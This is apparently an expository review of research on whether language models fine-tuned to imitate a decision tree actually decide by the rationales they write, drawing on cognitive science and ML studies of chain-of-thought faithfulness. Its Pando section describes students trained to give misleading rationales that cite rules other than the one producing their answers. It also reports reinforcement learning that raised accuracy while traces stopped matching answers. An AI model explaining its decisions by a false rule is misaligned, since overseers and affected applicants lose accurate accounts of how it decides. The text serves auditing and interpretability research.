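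Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if each intermediate state of one also corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and a machine running either would move between corresponding states in the same way. In his 1984 chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture*, Pylyshyn argues that a psychological model should be strongly equivalent to the mental process it describes. He proposed testing for this by looking at how the amount of work varies with the input. If one procedure slows down on long lists and the other doesn't, they are different procedures. Matching patterns of work are necessary for strong equivalence but do not prove it.

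In a 1966 memory experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Buller describes, people saw between one and six digits and then had to say whether a particular digit had been among them. They took longer when the list was longer, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. That suggests they scanned the whole list even after finding the digit, although a search that stopped at the digit would have given the same answers.

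The internal and parallel students differ in a similar way, since the first follows a single branch and the second checks every leaf. Timing won't distinguish them, because the loan tree runs two tests for every applicant and a standard language model puts each piece of text through the same number of layers, however easy the question is. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine the activations to find out, for example, whether the student compares missed payments with two when the debt ratio is 46%.

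Some psychologists have argued that evidence can't establish strong equivalence, because behaviour can't distinguish between models that behave identically. Pylyshyn replied by distinguishing a person's answers, which the model has to reproduce, from reaction times and spoken reports, which are evidence of how the person reached those answers. He warned that spoken reports can miss steps and can include rationalizations made up afterwards. A student's rationale is even weaker evidence, because training taught the student what to report.

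Buller objects instead that reaction times can favour one procedure over another only if each kind of computational step corresponds to a kind of brain state, so researchers have to study mental procedures and the brain together. The same argument supports studying a language model's activations alongside its answers.

### Tacit knowledge as shared causes

Gareth Evans proposed another way to choose between rules with the same results. Wright (1986) describes and criticizes it in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "is bald", which make 100 sentences. One theory of this language gives the meaning of each sentence separately and needs 100 axioms. Another needs only 21, with ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for combining a name with a predicate. Each sentence has the same meaning under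 both theories.

For Evans, speakers tacitly know the shorter theory if a single inner state helps cause their understanding of all ten sentences with a given name, and likewise for each predicate. There are two signs of this. Speakers who have met a name and a predicate in other sentences should understand a new sentence that combines them. And if illness or forgetting leaves them unable to understand one sentence, they should tend to lose their understanding of others that share its words. Martin Davies added a third sign. When speakers revise their understanding of one word, the change should carry over to every sentence containing it.

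Davies's sign suggests an experiment on a student of the loan tree. Suppose the lender lowers the debt limit from 40% to 35% and fine-tunes the student only on new examples of applicants with low savings and few missed payments. The old tree approved such applicants at a debt ratio of 38%, and the new one denies them. The lender then tests the student on an applicant with the same debt ratio, $9,000 in savings and four missed payments, whom the old tree denied and the new one approves. If the student uses one debt comparison for all its answers, its answer for this applicant should change too. If it stores a separate response for each sort of applicant, the answer will probably stay the same.

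Tacit knowledge in this sense is not belief. Evans contrasted a rat that avoids a poison with a person who believes that the substance is poisonous. The person can use that belief for many purposes, such as protecting their family or harming an enemy, while the rat's disposition only makes it avoid the poison. Likewise, the claim that a student computes by the tree is about what causes its answers and doesn't imply that the student believes anything about debt.

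Wright asks why anyone needs the shorter theory. One could keep the list of 100 meanings and add a separate causal claim, that a single state is involved in every sentence with a given name. Similarly, a table of the eight kinds of applicant, together with the claim that one debt comparison affects all the answers, amounts to much the same as "the student computes by the tree". This is a reasonable objection to Evans's theory of meaning, but it matters little here, because a lender who had established the table and the causal claims would know what they wanted to know. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends Davies's "mirror constraint", which requires a theory's structure to match the causal structure of the speaker's ability, and argues that Wright's own alternative presupposes it.

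Wright also notes that Evans counted 20 inner states for 21 axioms, with none for the axiom that combines names and predicates. Evans's language has only one way to combine them, but the loan tree's three comparisons can be combined in many ways. A student could make all three comparisons correctly but combine them differently from the tree, approving anyone who did well on at least two. Evidence that a student makes each comparison is therefore not evidence that it combines them as the tree does.

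Another objection to Davies's criterion is directly relevant to language models. Many neural networks spread each item of information over a large number of activations. Critics say that the criterion puts such networks in the same class as look-up tables, which seems wrong. A search for a single "debt state" could therefore miss a student that does use the debt test.

### Credit for a plausible rationale

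Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, considers language models that account for human decisions, such as choices between gambles, and argues that researchers too often treat the models' good predictions and plausible reasons as explanations. Wang separates predicting a choice, giving a sensible rationale for it, and explaining it, which requires that the account track whatever actually shaped the decision. A system that predicts well and gives a sensible rationale should be credited with only the first two.

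Wang says that to earn credit for explanation, researchers should state exactly what the account is meant to be right about, show that a weaker system could not pass the same test, choose evidence suited to the claim, and limit the conclusion to the setting they tested. Wang's weaker systems include a predictor with a narrator attached, which is how the savings student works, and a generator that writes reasons after being given the outcome, which resembles the justifying student. A test that either system would pass can't show that a student computes by the tree.

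In Wang's cases, the rationale explains a human choice and has to be true of the person, so it could describe the language model's own calculation perfectly and still be wrong. The student model in the loan case makes the decision itself, so its rationale has to describe its own calculation. Researchers can rerun that calculation with one thing changed, which they can't do with a person's choice.

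One of several opposing views Wang considers is that an explanation is good if it helps someone understand or contest a decision. This view has some force for the loan tree. If a student agreed with the tree on every possible application, an applicant who followed its advice would get the promised result, regardless of how the student reached its decisions. But real applications contain names, employers and free text, so nobody can test every possible one. Knowing that the student computes by the tree, unlike having a plausible rationale from it, would be a reason to expect agreement on the untested applications.

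### Does the parallel student compute the tree?

Let d, s and m be 1 if the debt ratio is above 40%, savings are above $5,000 and there are more than two missed payments, and 0 otherwise. The parallel student works out one product for each leaf:

- ds (approve)
- d(1 − s) (deny)
- (1 − d)m (deny)
- (1 − d)(1 − m) (approve)

Exactly one product is 1, and its leaf gives the answer. For the applicant with a 46% debt ratio, $3,000 in savings and two missed payments, d is 1 and the other two variables are 0, so the second product is 1 and the student denies the loan.

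This procedure is not strongly equivalent, under Buller's definition, to running the tree from the root. The parallel student lacks the tree's intermediate stage, at which only the debt result is known. The student also computes m for applicants with high debt, for whom the tree never tests missed payments.

Wang's first requirement is to state what the account is meant to be right about. If the path is meant to give the conditions that settled the answer, it is true of the parallel student, because the debt ratio and the savings settled this applicant's case and no number of missed payments would have changed the result. If the path is meant to report which tests the student performed and in what order, it is false. Lenders and applicants care about the conditions, and the loan tree itself can be rewritten as a rule list with a different order of checks without changing anybody's loan. It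 is therefore reasonable to say that the parallel student computes by the tree's rule but does not follow its sequence. Causal abstraction, which matches steps in a procedure to parts of a network, requires researchers to specify whether they are testing for the rule or the sequence.

The answer also depends on how the network obtains d. If all four products use the same debt comparison, a change to the limit affects every leaf, as it would in the tree. If each product has its own copy, further training could change one copy and not the others. Suppose the first leaf still required a debt ratio above 40%, but the limit for the last leaf rose to 45%. An applicant with a debt ratio of 42%, good savings and no missed payments would then match both leaves, which can't happen in a tree. Before that training, the two versions of the parallel student would have given identical answers to every application.

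## When the explanation is written before the answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A student that writes the loan tree's path before its decision therefore doesn't have to run the whole tree at once. For the applicant with a 46% debt ratio, $3,000 in savings and two missed payments, it first has to compare 46 with 40. Once it has written "which is above 40%", it has to move on to savings and compare 3,000 with 5,000. When it reaches the decision, both results are already in the text, and it only has to map that combination to "deny". The writing student works this way, and without its path its decisions are no better than guesses.

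Training divides up in the same way. If z₁ and z₂ are the two sentences of the path for application x, and y is the decision, then

π(z₁, z₂, y | x) = π(z₁ | x) × π(z₂ | x, z₁) × π(y | x, z₁, z₂)

The loss is minus the logarithm of this product, so it has a separate term for each sentence. During training, the earlier sentences always come from the correct text, a practice called teacher forcing. After training, the student builds on its own sentences.

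### Why steps can make a rule learnable

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) studied parity, a function that is simple to state but very hard to learn from answers alone. The input is a string of ones and zeros. Half of the positions count, but the network isn't told which. The answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even.

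Someone who knew all but one of the positions that matter would still do no better than a coin toss, because the missing digit can always turn odd into even. The usual training method makes many small changes to the weights, each improving the predictions slightly. It fails here because the predictions improve almost not at all until the whole set of positions is right, and a string of 32 digits has about 601 million possible sets of 16 positions.

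Written steps split the search into smaller ones. The researchers had the network write the parity of two of the positions that count at a time, then combine those results in pairs until one was left. For the first step, the network has to find the right pair of positions among only 496. Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network can learn parity this way with a number of training updates that grows polynomially with the length of the string, rather than exponentially as it does without the steps. The same argument applies to any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, including trees and linear scores, if the training text includes enough of the steps.

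The proof also covers a student that works from its own earlier steps instead of being given correct ones. If it would make no mistake at any step when given correct earlier steps, it will also write every step correctly on its own. The chance of a wrong final answer is therefore at most the sum of the chances of a mistake at each step when the earlier steps are correct. A student of the loan tree that errs 1% of the time on each of two comparisons and 1% of the time on the decision would get at most 3% of its written answers wrong.

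Wies and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. On strings of 32 digits, it learned the task easily with the intermediate results, but learned nothing in more than two million training steps without them.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* that a one-layer transformer can represent parity without writing any steps, so the obstacle is not the network's size. But training it to do so takes exponentially many examples if the training procedure has limited memory. In their version of the written steps, the network adds the digits that count toward the parity to a running result, one at a time. Given the result so far, only one digit of the input is correlated with the next result, and the trained network attends almost entirely to that digit. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with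 Chain of Thought* (2024) extends their finding to training without teacher forcing, as long as the training keeps the chain of steps consistent.

The loan tree is much easier to learn than parity. Suppose that each of its three conditions is true for half of all applicants, independently of the others. Savings alone then predict the tree's answer 75% of the time, and so do missed payments. The debt ratio alone predicts nothing, because the tree approves half of the applicants on each branch. It only determines which of the other two tests applies. A student trained on answers alone has to learn the debt ratio's role from combinations of features, whereas a student trained on paths has to produce the debt comparison in every example.

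### Correct paths and silent guesses

Cahlik and colleagues tested whether students can answer correctly without writing the explanation first. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo, Mistral 7B, Zephyr SFT and Phi-4 as students. The small models were a linear score with eight weights, a random decision tree with seven tests on two numbers, and a decision tree for mortgage applications, which used real applications from a US dataset. Each test set had 200 inputs.

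In the joint version, each input came with a command. For "ANSWER", the student had to give only the result, and for "EXPLAIN", it had to write out the calculation, ending with the result. It produced the two separately, so neither could influence the other. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it ended in the right result.

In another version, the student wrote a compact code before receiving either command, listing the outcome of each test and then the final result. For the loan applicant, the code would be "1,0,0", meaning above 40%, not above $5,000, and deny. The table gives the range across the five models, in percent.

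| | Seven-test tree | Mortgage tree |
|---|---|---|
| Silent answers correct | 45–52 | 81–86.5 |
| Explanations correct | 97.5–99.5 | 93.5–99 |
| Answers correct after a code | 71.5–87.5 | 97–100 |
| Explanations correct after a code | 71.5–87.5 | 97–100 |
| Answer and explanation agree after a code | 99.5–100 | 100 |

On the seven-test tree, students that almost always reached the right result when they wrote the explanation first were guessing when they had to answer directly. On the linear score, learning to explain may even have made direct answers less accurate. Mistral NeMo's direct answers were 89% correct when the researchers trained it on answers alone, and 53% correct when they mixed in explanations.

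The linear score also shows that knowing a rule isn't enough to apply it without writing out the calculation. In one test, the researchers trained the models on many other linear scores, then gave them a prompt with five worked examples that showed a new score's weights. The models wrote correct calculations for 99% to 100% of the inputs, but when they answered without writing the calculation, they were right only 45.5% to 51.5% of the time.

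The compact code made answers and explanations agree, but on the seven-test tree it made the explanations worse. In a full explanation, the model states each threshold before giving the result of the comparison, but in the code it has to give the result without stating the threshold first. Llama 3 8B got 99.5% of the first outcomes in its codes right, 96% of the fourth and 74.5% of the seventh. Its explanations then repeated every outcome in the codes, including the wrong ones. For about a quarter of the inputs, it gave a wrong answer and an explanation that matched the answer but misdescribed the tree.

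Cahlik and colleagues suspected that the students were copying from the code. To check, they randomly flipped outcomes and final results in codes that Llama 3 8B had written. Almost all the changes carried through to both the explanations and the answers. They give no numbers for this result and report it for only one model. The code ended with the final result, so the student could have produced its answer by copying the last digit and ignoring the others. Flipping an early digit and letting the student write the rest of the code would show whether the later digits depend on the earlier ones.

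The training set was small, which matters most for the silent answers. A tree with seven levels can have 128 leaves, so 2,000 training inputs provide only about 16 examples per leaf even if they are spread evenly. Each explanation includes up to seven of the tree's thresholds, while a silent example gives only a yes or no. The students' silent guessing therefore doesn't establish a limit on what a language model can learn. The models in *Pando* learned shallower trees silently from 100,000 examples.

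The mortgage students' silent answers were much better than chance. The mortgage tree had only a few tests and followed ordinary ideas about lending, so general knowledge may have helped. A student that writes a path through such a tree might not need the path to get the answer.

### Training on the wrong steps

If written steps help because of what they mean, training on irrelevant steps should remove the benefit. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), using mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They solved each maze with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first, and recorded every square it considered and the estimated length of a route through that square. They then trained a transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each followed by this record and the correct route.

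They trained a second network on shuffled logs, so each maze came with another maze's log but its own correct route. The equivalent for the loan tree would be to train a student on one applicant's details and decision, with another applicant's path between them.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 mazes with the logs written in English. The table shows the percentage of correct routes on mazes of the kind used in training and on an unfamiliar kind with long corridors.

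| Text before the route in training | New network, familiar mazes | New network, corridor mazes | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, corridor mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| The maze's own log | 79.9 | 54.0 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Another maze's log | 83.3 | 52.6 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

For the new network, training on swapped logs, which were unrelated to the mazes they accompanied, worked about as well as training on true ones, and both worked far better than training without logs. With another type of training maze, the network trained on swapped logs scored 89.1%, against 56.2% for the one trained on true logs. The content of the swapped logs could not have helped the network find the routes, so it must have worked them out from the mazes themselves.

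Valmeekam and colleagues found that swapping only some of the logs lowered accuracy, while swapping all of them brought it back up. They conclude that the steps need to be consistent rather than meaningful. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest treating the steps as text the model has learned to add to its prompt because it makes a correct solution more likely, whether or not a person can interpret it. Cahlik and colleagues point out that extra text also gives a network more computation before it has to answer. This benefit doesn't depend on what the text means.

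Qwen3-8B's results are less favourable to this view, although Valmeekam and colleagues consider them largely consistent with the others. Training on swapped logs gave it no advantage over training on routes alone. True logs raised its accuracy on corridor mazes by 21 points, and every correct route there followed a valid log. The researchers note that its earlier training may have included maze problems, which would explain why it did so well without logs. Students of a loan tree also start as pre-trained language models, so Qwen3-8B is the closer comparison.

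The experiment with swapped logs shows that a network can write steps and find its answers some other way. A network trained on true logs might not do the same, because its training was different. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore checked how closely the networks trained on true logs followed A*. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of the correct routes came after a valid log. In a separate experiment with fewer mazes, this share fell from 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest ones, where only 16.2% of the routes were correct. A network trained on mazes solved only five of 100 trivial problems with open space between start and goal. A* would have solved them all, so the network had not learned the algorithm in general.

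*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar result for grade-school arithmetic. As the problems became harder, the share of correct answers with invalid steps rose from 0.5% to 7.5% and then to 31.6%.

The network may still have relied on an invalid log, because the checker rejects a log for a single error even if it contains thousands of correct tokens. In 8.24% of all responses from the network trained on true logs, the log obeyed A*'s rules but led to a different route from the one the network gave. These cases are more telling, because they show that the network did not simply read its answer off the log.

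Further training can also weaken the link between the explanation and the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes whether or not the logs were valid. One network's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct routes with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A lender that fine-tuned a student on the loan tree's paths and then rewarded it only for correct decisions would risk the same result.

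Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained student models on steps that were wrong instead of irrelevant. The models answered questions about a supplied text. For each training question, a rule-based program wrote two steps, the first naming the type of question and the second quoting the fact needed to answer it. In the wrong version, the type and the fact were both incorrect, but the final answer was still right.

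Training on correct steps produced higher scores than training on wrong steps in four of seven comparisons across three datasets. On questions about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.88% after training on wrong steps, 52.88% after correct steps and 60.33% after answers alone. The larger Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.30%, 82.02% and 82.88%, respectively. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, Llama-3.2-1B scored 28.9% with wrong steps and 33.7% with correct ones. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the student models learn the structure of the steps and ignore their meaning.

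However, the wrong steps may have been less wrong than intended. On the search-engine questions, students trained on incorrect facts quoted the right fact more often than students trained on correct facts (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen3-1.7B, and 43.9% against 21.4% for Llama-3.2-1B). Some of the students trained on wrong steps may therefore have had useful text in their context when they answered.

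Most of these students could also answer well without any steps, so they had little need to write them. The students trained on Cahlik and colleagues' seven-test tree, however, could not answer without writing out steps. The loan tree is simple enough for a student to learn with or without written steps, so neither group of experiments settles how such a student would decide.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that any meaning a reader finds in written steps may be accidental, though they do not claim that the steps are never meaningful. They argue that people should base their trust on checking the solution. For a small tree, a program can make this check by running the tree on the same application, but this does not show whether the written path produced the decision.

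### When the text is the only memory

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that has to do its calculation in the steps it writes. They designed MicroPy, a small programming language that can in principle express any computation, and trained a transformer with 59.5 million weights to execute MicroPy programs by writing out the steps.

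Each step either looks something up, such as the current value of a variable, or rewrites an expression. For example, when a program chooses between two expressions based on a condition, the network replaces the choice with the selected expression. A separate program called PENCIL then deletes the finished working, keeps its result and gives the network the updated text, so each step starts from a description of the current state of the program being run. If the network wrote the wrong value for a variable, later steps would use it.

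The training programs were random and did nothing useful, so the network could not have learned shortcuts from their purpose. They ran for at most 128 lines. Xu and colleagues tested the network on 252 programs written by people for tasks such as adding and multiplying binary numbers or solving small logic puzzles. The longest ran for 7,552 lines. The network predicted every token of every step correctly.

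A network that makes no mistakes when given correct earlier steps also makes none when it builds on steps it wrote itself, by the argument Wies and colleagues used for parity. The result shows that a network can learn to apply written rules by their meaning, even to programs much longer than any it was trained on.

Success depended on how well the training examples covered the different kinds of operation. Xu and colleagues made sure the examples covered every kind, and trained the network on about 500 billion tokens. With thinner coverage, the network made errors. In one test, it copied a list of 52 entries correctly except for one object's name, which it replaced with another. Another version failed on functions that take no inputs because its training had not included any. The reported success comes from a single training run.

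The mazes differ from MicroPy because the maze network still has the entire maze in its input after writing a log and can find a route without using the log. A student of the loan tree can likewise decide without using the path it wrote, because the application stays in its input throughout. A lender could prevent this by having the student write the path in a fixed form and then make the decision with that path as its only information about the applicant.

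### Changing the steps after training

Swapping steps in the training data produces a different student, so it doesn't test whether an existing student uses the steps it writes. For that, a tester has to change those steps after training and see whether the decision changes.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that when researchers replaced an intermediate value that a language model had written, the model often continued from the new value rather than from the earlier steps, so its final answer changed too. The researchers compare these written values to variables in a computer program.

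For the loan applicant, a tester could make the following changes, all while leaving the application as it is:

| Text before the decision | Student that decides from the path | Student that decides from the application |
|---|---|---|
| The correct path | Deny | Deny |
| The savings result flipped to "above $5,000" | Approve | Deny |
| The path of an applicant with a 25% debt ratio and no missed payments | Approve | Deny |
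| No path | A guess | Deny |

Flipping the debt result is more informative than flipping the savings result because it tests whether the text controls which comparison comes next as well as the final decision. If the text reads "The debt ratio is 46%, which is not above 40%", a student that follows the tree has to check missed payments next instead of savings. It should find that there are two, which is not above the tree's threshold of two, and approve the loan.

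A student that follows such flips may still be able to decide without the text. In training, the path and the decision always agreed, so even the internal student, which has its answer before it writes, could have learned to copy its final decision from the path. A flip makes the path conflict with the application, which never happened in training. Which one the student follows in that conflict doesn't show which one it needed when they agreed.

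If a flip doesn't change the student's answer, the reason is also unclear. The student may have ignored the path, or it may have checked the false sentence against the application and corrected it. Swapping in another applicant's whole path avoids an obviously false comparison, but the numbers in that path still conflict with the application, so the student may correct those instead.

Deleting the path tests whether the student needs it, but the test is fair only if the student was also trained to answer directly, as Cahlik and colleagues' jointly trained students were. Otherwise, the student may fail only because the request is unfamiliar. Deletion also removes the extra computation that comes with writing, which seems to have helped the maze network regardless of content. If accuracy falls without a path, the tester should therefore also try irrelevant text of the same length. If that restores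 accuracy, the student needed the extra computation rather than the path.

Together, these tests can provide strong evidence that a student is the writing student. Such a student should guess when it has no path or only filler, and its decisions should follow flipped and swapped paths at all four leaves. The students of the seven-test tree come close to meeting these criteria. They guessed without written steps, and one followed flipped codes, but the researchers did not test whether changing an early step altered later steps.

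Even then, the text would account for only part of the calculation, because the student still compares 46 with 40 inside the network and writes only the result. A program can check that result for every application, so a lender could catch a false comparison before acting on the decision. This works only while the student writes its path first. If the lender later asked for decisions alone, to save time or money, a student that relies on writing out the path would be guessing.

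## When the explanation is written after the answer

Researchers can also train a student to decide first and explain afterwards. For the applicant with a 46% debt ratio and $3,000 in savings, it would write "Deny, because the debt ratio is above 40% and savings are not above $5,000." If x is the application, y the decision and z the rationale, the probability of this text is

π(y, z | x) = π(y | x) × π(z | x, y)

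The factor for the decision does not contain z. The rationale doesn't exist yet when the student writes "Deny", so it can't have produced the decision. At best, it describes how the student reached the decision, and nothing in the set-up guarantees that the description is faithful. For this reason, *SCOTT* (2023), a method for training small models on rationales, puts the rationale first.

An explanation written after the answer can still accurately report how the student reached it. In a transformer, each new token can use the activations computed for earlier ones. If the student compared 46 with 40 before writing "Deny", the result may be available when it writes "the debt ratio is above 40%". But the application is also in its input, so the student could write the same sentence by making the comparison again, or by starting from "Deny" and finding a reason that fits.

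A model that answers first also can't use written steps to work out its answer. For example, a large model trained to give the explanations of Cahlik and colleagues' seven-test decision tree would have to guess the answer and then explain its guess.

Even so, training on rationales can improve the answers that come before them. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained small language models on commonsense questions, with rationales from a larger model. On one set of questions, GPT-2 was right 63.11% of the time after training on answers alone, 67.20% with rationales before the answers and 70.92% with rationales after them. Shuffling the words of each rationale lowered accuracy to 34.56% when the rationale came before the answer, but only to 69.56% when it came after.

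The rationale came after the answer, so it can't have helped GPT-2 while it was answering. It must have helped during training, when the same weights had to fit both the answer and the rationale. Coherent reasoning wasn't needed, since rationales with their words shuffled worked almost as well. So if a lender adds the loan tree's paths after the decisions in its training data and the student becomes more accurate, that isn't evidence that the student decides by those paths.

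### Deciding by one tree and explaining by another

*Pando* trained some students to explain their answers by the wrong rule. It used three yes-or-no decisions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether to violate a safety policy under varying levels of oversight. Each input had ten fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. Each student had its own randomly generated decision tree, which tested one to four of these fields. Every path through a tree tested all of that tree's fields, so a tree of depth 4 had 16 leaves.

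The students all started as Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each trained on 100,000 examples, which used about 1,000 different wordings so that the student could not rely on the phrasing. The examples took one of three forms:

- **Answer only.** The student learned to write "yes" or "no".
- **Truthful rationale.** The answer came with a reason from the tree, such as "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70".
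- **Misleading rationale.** The answer still came from the tree, but the reason came from a second tree of the same depth that shared no fields with the first.

The researchers used 20 students for each combination of decision, depth and form, 720 in all. They kept a student only if it gave the tree's answer on more than 95% of held-out inputs, and otherwise trained a new one to replace it.

A loan student trained on misleading rationales would deny the applicant because of the debt ratio and savings, but write "Deny, because the applicant rents and has changed jobs twice." It would match the loan tree's answers as closely as a student trained on truthful rationales would. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore produce something like the savings student.

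The second tree doesn't affect the answer, so the same stated reasons would accompany both approvals and denials. Someone who collected many of these explanations could become suspicious. A false rule that usually gives the right answer, as the savings rule does, would be harder to notice.

### What an auditor learns from the rationale

The researchers then tested how well an auditor made up of two language models could predict each student's answers. GPT-5.1 saw ten inputs with the student's answers and wrote down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 more inputs. In some runs, the auditor also saw the student's rationales for the ten inputs. The researchers produced each rationale by supplying the answer and the word "because", then letting the student continue for ten tokens.

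In other runs, the auditor instead saw the output of a tool that examines the network:

- Gradient attribution measures how much a tiny change in the numbers representing each field would shift the balance between "yes" and "no".
- Relevance patching is a variant that uses modified rules to trace the answer back through the network's layers.
- The logit lens turns the activations of a middle layer into words, as if that layer were the last.
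- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, which have labels such as "car brands and models".
- Circuit tracing draws a graph of how such features influence each other and the answer.

The table shows the percentage of answers that the auditor predicted correctly, averaged over the three decisions and all four depths.

| Shown in addition to the ten examples | Answer-only students | Truthful students | Misleading students |
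|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The student's rationales | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Truthful rationales raised the auditor's accuracy by almost nine points, more than any tool did. Accuracy was still well below 100%, partly because a ten-token rationale has room for only one or two conditions, and because ten examples reach at most ten of the 16 leaves in the deepest trees.

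Misleading rationales lowered accuracy by about two points, roughly the same as the margin of error on each figure. Their effect is clearer in the rules the auditor wrote down. The researchers scored how well these rules named the right fields, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missing and extra fields. The score fell from 64.2 with examples alone to 56.2 with misleading rationales. With truthful rationales, it rose from 60.1 to 80.5.

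In a later recap, one of the *Pando* researchers noted that students trained only on answers sometimes gave informative reasons. They did not do so reliably, and *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows one that wrote no reason when asked.

### Why a good explanation leaves little for the tools to add

Suppose an auditor can already predict a student perfectly from its rationales. A tool that examines the network can't improve on that, however well it works. *Pando* makes this precise with an upper bound on how much a tool can help. Let D be the examples, V the rationales, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the student's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information, then

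0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information I measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the rationales and the new input. If I is 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the rationales already determine every answer, I is zero and the tool cannot raise accuracy.

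The proof starts from the best predictor, which always chooses the more probable answer. If the probability of "yes" is p, this predictor is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. The tool's output changes p to p′, so accuracy can rise by no more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average change in terms of the information the tool provides.

Because of the bound, the researchers needed students with missing or misleading rationales. If simply prompting a student would have revealed its rule, a tool that does well on that student may have added nothing.

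This kind of test also can't measure how well a tool reveals the way a student produces its answers. A lender that trained a student on the loan tree can already use the tree to predict the student's answers, but it doesn't know how the student produces them. A tool that revealed whether the student makes one debt comparison or two could be very useful to the lender, but it would score nothing on this test if both designs gave the same answers.

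### What the tools pick up

With answer-only and misleading students, the two gradient-based tools improved the auditor's predictions by about three to five points over examples alone. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Gradient-based tools helped more when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points.

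To find out why the tools differed, the researchers studied 80 answer-only students of car-buying rules. They used each tool's output to calculate an importance score for each of the five fields with two possible values, such as colour. A useful score for colour should be high when the student's rule tests colour and low when it doesn't. They then calculated what percentage of the total variation in the scores came from which field was scored, from the field's value, and from whether the rule used it.

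| Tool | Which field | The field's value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Logit lens | 46.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

With relevance patching, colour scored 10.0 on average when the rule used it and 1.8 when it did not. Logit lens scores depended mostly on the field, regardless of the rule. Similarly, the feature labels from one version of the sparse autoencoder mentioned the car's condition about 123 times on average when the rule used it and 110 times when it did not. The text always mentions condition, so features about it are always active. The researchers conclude that such tools mainly show what the network represents, whereas gradients show what affects its answer.

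The unsuccessful tools were at some disadvantage. Wang and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the original Gemma model rather than on the fine-tuned students. They also found that fine-tuning had damaged the students' general abilities, so they retrained 80 answer-only students from the original model with a different method that preserved more of those abilities. The logit lens tended to improve more on students whose general knowledge and conversation improved more. The logit lens's poor results may be partly due to how the students were trained.

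The advantage of the gradient-based tools is also less impressive when compared with a program that never examined the network. The program generated 200,000 random trees, kept those that matched the ten examples and had them vote on each new input. It scored 77.1% on answer-only students and 78.5% on misleading ones, about the same as gradient attribution or slightly better. Knowing that the rule was a tree helped about as much as seeing which fields affected the answer.

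An auditor's results can also vary widely between attempts. Wang and colleagues ran the relevance-patching auditor five times on the same student, whose tree had three levels. It wrote a different rule almost every time, and the rules' accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. In the original experiments, an AI agent spent about 25 hours testing 78 versions of the auditor, and the best one beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

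Gradient attribution could still expose the false explanation from the loan student that cites renting and job changes, because it would probably show that the decision depends on the debt ratio and savings. The recap of *Pando* warns that such success may not carry over to real audits, because each field in the experiment had its own few words in the input. Even a perfect list of the fields that matter couldn't distinguish the loan tree from the linear score, because both use the same three fields.

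### One copy of the rule or two

*Pando* calls a rationale faithful if it describes the rule that the researchers planted. The definition used so far is stricter because it requires the rationale to describe whatever produced the answer.

A student with truthful rationales could meet the first standard but not the second if it held two copies of the tree, one for deciding and one for explaining. For the loan applicant, it would compare 46 with 40 in the first copy to reach "Deny", then compare them again in the second copy when it writes the reason. Both copies give the right result, so the answer and the text would always agree. But the text would describe the copy used for explaining, and it would be true of the decision only because the two copies happen to match.

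The students with misleading rationales make this possibility hard to dismiss. They had to learn one tree for their answers and another for their explanations, with the same training settings as the truthful students, so a network of this size has room for two trees of the same depth. In truthful students, training might well settle on a single copy of the tree, since one would serve for both answers and explanations. But the loss doesn't require this, and neither does the 95% threshold, which applies only to answers.

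The difference may not matter to the applicant until the lender changes the debt limit and retrains the student on new decisions. A student with a single copy of the rule should then start to cite the new limit, while one with two copies could keep citing the old one. Researchers have directly tested whether explanations follow such changes in behaviour.

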